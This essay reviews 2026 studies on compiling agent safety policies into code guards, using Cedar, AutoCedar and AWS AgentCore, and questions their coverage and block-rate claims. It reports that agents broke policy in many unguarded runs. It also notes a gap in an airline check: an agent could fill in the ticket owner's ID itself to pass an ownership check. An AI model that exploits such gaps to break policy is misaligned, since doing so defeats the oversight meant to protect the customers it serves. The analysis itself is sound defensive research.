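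In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) wanted to test rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 tasks such as checking patient records and ordering medication. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they had GPT-5.2 write 50 clauses from a description of the assistant and its tools. They got another 38 from an automated hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it.

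They then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each clause.

| What happened to the clause | Number |
|---|---|
| Out of scope: background information, a demand on the system as a whole, or something the tools can't do | 31 |
| In scope, but code probably can't enforce it | 23 |
| Enforceable, but only with medical knowledge that the team lacked | 10 |
| Enforceable, and the benchmark already enforced it | 1 |
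| Enforceable, and the team coded it | 23 |

Twenty-four clauses had a working check, including one that the benchmark already enforced. That is 27% of the policy's clauses, 42% of the clauses in scope, or 71% of those that code could enforce. All three are reasonable measures of coverage, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its denominator.

The same exercise on two other policies gave higher shares. Code could enforce 42 of 51 in-scope clauses in τ²-bench's airline policy and 17 of 18 in CAR-bench's policy for its in-car assistant. Across all three policies, code could enforce 93 of 126 in-scope clauses (74%), and all but five of the 93 need only simple checks, such as comparing a tool's arguments with a database. Datla and colleagues found that only 12% of their rules could be tested from a system's inputs and outputs, but they worked mostly with regulations and management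 standards, which seldom describe tool calls.

The 74% also holds only if the developer may change the application. For example, Hong and colleagues count a confirmation clause as enforceable because the software itself can ask the customer a fixed question, rather than relying on the agent to ask. The medical policy is probably easier to enforce than a real hospital's, because GPT-5.2 wrote its first 50 clauses under instructions to produce verifiable rules.

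Few benchmarks have policies this precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, and 49 gave the agent no policy. Another 19 had only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven had clauses that someone could verify. The team tried to reconstruct policies for some of the others from their expected answers, but those answers sometimes conflicted. In one benchmark for sales software, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about whether a lead was qualified, but answer an almost identical question in another task.

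With the hand-coded rules switched on, agents completed more tasks.

| Tasks | Agent | Runs with a violation, no guard | Tasks completed, no guard → guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% → 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% → 70% |
| In-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% → 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% → 67% |

The airline gains could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the guard's error messages help the agent find a permitted alternative, which fits what they saw in the recorded runs. This is decent evidence that well-chosen rules don't have to make an agent less useful.

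They report no violations with the guard on, but they did not measure this. The claim follows from the design, since the guard refuses every call that breaks one of its rules, and it covers only the clauses they coded. Some checks rely on information from the agent. To verify that a customer owns a ticket, the airline guard adds a `user_id` argument to the cancellation tool and compares it with the ticket's owner. The description suggests that the agent fills in this argument. If so, an agent that has looked up the ticket could enter the owner's ID.

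### A pipeline from the same policy to Cedar

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) fed the same policy into a pipeline built at the company Sondera. The pipeline writes rules in Cedar, an open-source access-control language from Amazon Web Services.

A Cedar rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`, specifies who can or cannot take which action on which resource, and can include conditions. Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. Cedar evaluates each request separately (InfoQ, 2026), so earlier events affect a decision only if other software records them and passes them to Cedar.

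One of the medical rules looks like this when shortened to a single tool:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
  context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false
};
```

In the pipeline's first step, a program turns the tool definitions into a schema, which lists the actions and arguments that rules may refer to. Gemini 3 Pro then reads the schema, the assistant's instructions and the policy, and proposes a set of rules.

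A deterministic critic checks the proposal with Cedar's own software. It looks for syntax errors, names that aren't in the schema, rules that can never have an effect and rules that contradict one another. It returns any errors to the generator, up to three times.

The model critic compares the rules with the policy's meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores them against a rubric, and a second call to the same model reviews the judgment. This is the only step that could detect a missing or misread clause, but Mondl and colleagues don't report its scores or how many faults it found. They also describe the end of the loop in two ways, one requiring the rules to pass both critics and the other requiring them to pass only the deterministic critic.

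Finally, Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed further rules from the server code that Hong and colleagues had written for their own tests. Mondl and colleagues explain that nobody could derive these rules from the policy text alone and that a fair comparison required them.

### What the published rules cover

According to the abstract, the Cedar rules cover "substantially more" of the policy than the 23 hand-coded clauses. The paper gives no count, but its appendix prints every rule, labeled with its source.

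| Source of the rule | Rules | Policy bullets with at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | 19 | 17 |
| Server code | 20 | – |
| Total | 39 | 17 |

The pipeline generated rules for 17 numbered bullets, and more than half of the rule set came from code that Hong and colleagues had already written.

The appendix also describes the policy as having 56 bullets, not 88 clauses, without explaining how the two counts relate. The pipeline covers 17 of the 56 bullets, or 30%. If each of those 17 contains one clause, the pipeline covers fewer clauses than the hand-written code, which covers 23. If they contain the average number (88/56, or about 1.6), it covers about 27, slightly more than the hand-written code. For the claim to hold, the 17 bullets would have to contain unusually many separate clauses, and the paper gives no evidence that they do.

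Some of the 19 rules overlap. Three check that a new entry refers to a patient, in slightly different ways. Each of these fired four times in the tests, probably on the same four calls.

Twelve of the 19 also depend on facts that a separate program works out from the conversation, and this program can change what a clause means. The policy requires the assistant to restate the patient's identity before any write, using at least the name and date of birth, the record number, or both. According to the comments in the rule file, the program looks for the record number and the date of birth, so an assistant that gave only the name and date of birth would be refused. The program can also be too lenient. It treats a user's words such as "checked" or "none" as confirmation that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies, although they could refer to something else. Mondl and colleagues don't say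 whether a person or a model wrote this program.

Other rules could cause trouble in live use:

- After a tool error, the policy tells the assistant to stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. The Cedar rule forbids every tool call while the last tool result is an error. If only a successful call clears that flag, the first error ends the assistant's work for the session. This is the same kind of deadlock that Yu and colleagues found in the shop's authentication rule.
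- The policy lets a clinician authorise a backdated entry, and one rule respects this. A rule from the server code refuses any medication order dated more than an hour from the current time, whoever authorised it. Because `forbid` always wins in Cedar, the exception has no effect on medication orders.
- Another server rule refuses any referral or test request whose priority is something other than "stat", meaning immediate. A rule from the policy text refuses "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine request can therefore pass only if it leaves the priority out.

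The deterministic critic can't detect these problems. Cedar treats facts such as "dated within the last hour" and "the user authorised backdating" as unrelated yes-or-no values, and two `forbid` rules never contradict each other. The last two faults also come partly from rules that the pipeline didn't generate.

### Why a block rate doesn't measure coverage

Mondl and colleagues support their claim by replaying recorded runs of the medical assistant through the Cedar rules and counting the runs that the rules would have blocked. In the raw condition, the assistant had only two generic web tools, one for reading and one for writing. In the typed condition, it had eight specific tools. In the guarded condition, it had the same eight tools, and the hand-coded rules protected them.

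| Tasks | Condition | Violations found by Hong and colleagues | Runs blocked by Cedar | Blocked among runs that attempted a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Raw | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Original | Typed | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Original | Guarded | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Typed | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Guarded | 0.0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

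The paper says that Cedar's block rate is "consistently higher" than the violation rate because the paper's rules cover more of the policy. But the block rate is lower in both raw rows, and where it is higher, wider coverage is only one possible reason.

A block rate adds correct blocks and false refusals together:

block rate = v × recall + (1 − v) × false positive rate

Here v is the share of runs that really violate the policy. Very different guards can produce the 57.7% in the second row:

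| Runs that violate the policy | Violations caught | Compliant runs blocked | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| 80% | 72% | 0% | 58% |
| 23% | 100% | 45% | 58% |

The first guard is perfect, the second misses more than a quarter of the violations, and the third blocks nearly half of the compliant runs. Mondl and colleagues did not label the runs independently, which would be necessary to tell the guards apart.

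The last column of the results has the same problem. A single rule forbidding every write would block all the runs in that column, matching or beating the 39 Cedar rules in every row, although it expresses nothing in the policy. The original tasks are ordinary clinical work, not designed to provoke violations, so a guard that blocks all 89 runs that include a write would be useless unless the assistant could fix the problem and try again.

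All 89 blocks may have been correct, since the policy forbids writing to a record without explicit confirmation and GPT-5 may not have asked for it. Two rules, one on confirmation and one on restating the patient's identity, fired 416 times each, more than any others. Both read the same flag, `pending_write_confirmed`, so these are probably the same 416 calls counted twice. They are also the only write rules that name the generic writing tool, so they probably account for most of the blocks in the raw condition. If the program that sets the flag fails to recognise valid confirmations, most of the 89 blocks could be false refusals without any change in the block rate.

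The guarded row gives some reason for suspicion, because Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs with a write even though Hong and colleagues' server already has a step in which the user sees the patient's details and replies "CONFIRM". Mondl and colleagues attribute these blocks to the parts of the policy that the hand-coded rules don't cover. Some may instead be runs in which the server also refused a first attempt and the assistant then corrected it, because the replay apparently counts a run as blocked if any call in it breaks a rule.

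The paper's own figures show that Cedar can block a run that attempts no write, although the paper states that it can't. In the typed condition, Cedar blocked 173 runs, of which 79 attempted a write and 94 only read data. In the raw condition, it blocked just two read-only runs, mainly because the rules on reading name the specific tools. The tasks and the policy were the same in both conditions, so this part of the block rate depends on binding rather than on how much of the policy the rules cover.

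Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks the assistant could still complete, but the earlier study allows a rough estimate. In the guarded condition, the assistant completed about 201 of 300 tasks, and Cedar blocked 167 runs. If both counts come from the same 300 runs, at least 68 runs were both successful and blocked. Some of those blocks may have been correct, since the benchmark doesn't check compliance with the policy, but someone should have reviewed them.

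In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) used a better test on another Cedar generator. Before their system writes a policy, it builds a target from small statements that a person or a model has approved. The target has "floors", requests that the policy must allow, and "ceilings", limits on what it may allow. A policy that refused everything would satisfy every ceiling but fail the floors.

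Their results also distinguish between the requests a rule set can express and those it decides correctly. They took 316 requests from requirements documents in healthcare, education and conference management. The generated vocabulary could express 270 of them (85%), and the policy decided 268 of those correctly. When the same model wrote the policy directly, the policy could express 253 (80%) but decided only 109 correctly. The two methods would have looked similar if only coverage had been measured.

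On 200 other cases with reference policies, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 (89%), compared with 132 (66%) for direct generation. These cases are access-control requirements, which are simpler than most agent policies. The approved target can still be wrong. If a clause lets a band's members download its album but the vocabulary records only a "band member" role, members of any band can download it. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check would detect this error.

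### The clauses that drop out

Some clauses, like the record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act, apply to an organisation or its systems rather than to the agent. Hong and colleagues give the example "No PII should be stored persistently" (PII is personally identifying information). Leaving such clauses out of the rule set is correct as long as somebody else is responsible for them.

Vague standards are more tempting to encode. The medical policy requires the assistant to retrieve only the data it needs, and the Cedar version forbids queries for more than 50 records, a limit that isn't in the policy. According to a comment, legitimate queries in the recorded runs typically ask for ten or fewer records, yet the rule fired 139 times. A coverage measure would count this bullet as covered, but the rule would block a clinician who needs 60 lab results and let an assistant fetch 40 irrelevant ones.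 Hong and colleagues describe a similar choice for the airline's clause "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". Code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", which is easy to enforce but would block almost everyone who asks in a normal sentence.

A guard on tool calls also can't enforce conditions on what the agent says. For example, bullet 6.2 of the medical policy forbids claiming that an action is complete without verifying it, and an assistant can break it without calling a tool. Mondl and colleagues dropped this bullet and four of the policy's eight sections for such reasons, including the sections on how the assistant presents itself and frames clinical reasoning. They list most of their omissions, but bullet 2.3 has no rule and isn't on the list.

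Whether a clause about order or timing can be enforced depends on where the steps take place. The airline policy requires the agent to obtain the customer's details before the trip details. Both steps happen in conversation, so Hong and colleagues classify the clause as unenforceable unless the developer splits the agent into stages. If each step is a tool call, the guard needs only a record of earlier calls to enforce the order. Cedar has no such record, and the separate program provides one for the medical rules.

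Other clauses never become rules because they depend on information the guard doesn't have. Ten medical clauses need expert knowledge, such as which dosage units suit each drug. Sometimes a clause becomes a rule but loses its exception. For example, the policy forbids repeating a failed write unless the assistant can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The recorded runs contain no such confirmation, so the Cedar rule forbids every repeat. The bullet counts as covered, but the guard would block a retry that the policy permits.

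### What AWS documents about its own services

AWS sells two services that turn policy text into formal rules. Automated Reasoning checks test a model's answers against a policy. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore tests an agent's tool calls, so only the second is a guard in the sense used here. For example, if a chatbot described the refund policy correctly but its agent tried to issue a refund that the policy forbids, only the second service could stop it.

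*VERAFI* (2025), a paper on financial agents, summarises the 2025 research by Bayless and colleagues behind Automated Reasoning checks. A language model translates the policy into logical constraints for an SMT solver and keeps a plain-language version of each rule beside the formal one, so a reviewer who can't read the logic can still read what the rule is supposed to mean. But if the model misses a clause, that clause has neither version.

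AWS made AgentCore's policy service generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The service checks calls at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* asks for sentences that specify who may do what and when, such as allowing a named user to process refunds below $500, and warns against vague conditions such as a "reasonable" amount. Working from such sentences is very different from reading a company handbook, because a person has already found the clauses and made them precise.

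AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two checks that the service runs on each generated policy. It first compares the policy with the tool schema, then uses mathematical analysis to detect whether the policy allows everything, refuses everything or contains impossible conditions, such as requiring a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. AWS claims that this feedback "significantly improves the accuracy" of the policies but gives no figure, test set or definition of accuracy. According to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*, the record of each request includes validation results and potential issues for the policies that the service wrote, but not for clauses it left out.

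A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on earlier tool calls. A bank can forbid a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account within the past 15 minutes. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the service generates such rules from a whole document:

1. It splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside those that Dogwood can't express.
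3. It translates the rest, using the names in the tool schema.
4. It validates each translation and retries the ones that fail, for a limited number of rounds.

The second step is meant to stop an unsuitable clause from becoming a rule that passes validation but enforces the wrong thing. AWS's examples of such clauses mostly match the types above. One requires agents to act in the customer's best financial interest. Another limits a customer to ten transfers a day across all sessions, but the guard has access to only one session. A third bans wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays, but Dogwood has no calendar. A fourth requires the system to redact a Social Security number, but the guard can only allow or refuse calls, not edit them.

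Even the published translations involve choices that the bank should check. One clause blocks a transfer if the total transferred in 12 hours would exceed $50,000. The generated rule counts attempts, including refused ones, and AWS calls this the safer reading. But if an agent mistypes a transfer as $60,000, the guard will refuse it and then refuse even a $100 transfer for the next 12 hours. AWS acknowledges that validation can't confirm a policy "says what its author meant" and leaves that judgment to the document's owner.

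The service returns the policies with their source sentences and a list of the rules it set aside. No published test shows how accurate or complete either list is, but a customer can use them to calculate the share of identified rules that the service translated. If a document yields 40 policies, each from one rule, and 10 rules set aside, that share is 80%. A clause lost when the service split the document would be in neither list, so the customer would still have to compare both with the original text to find it.
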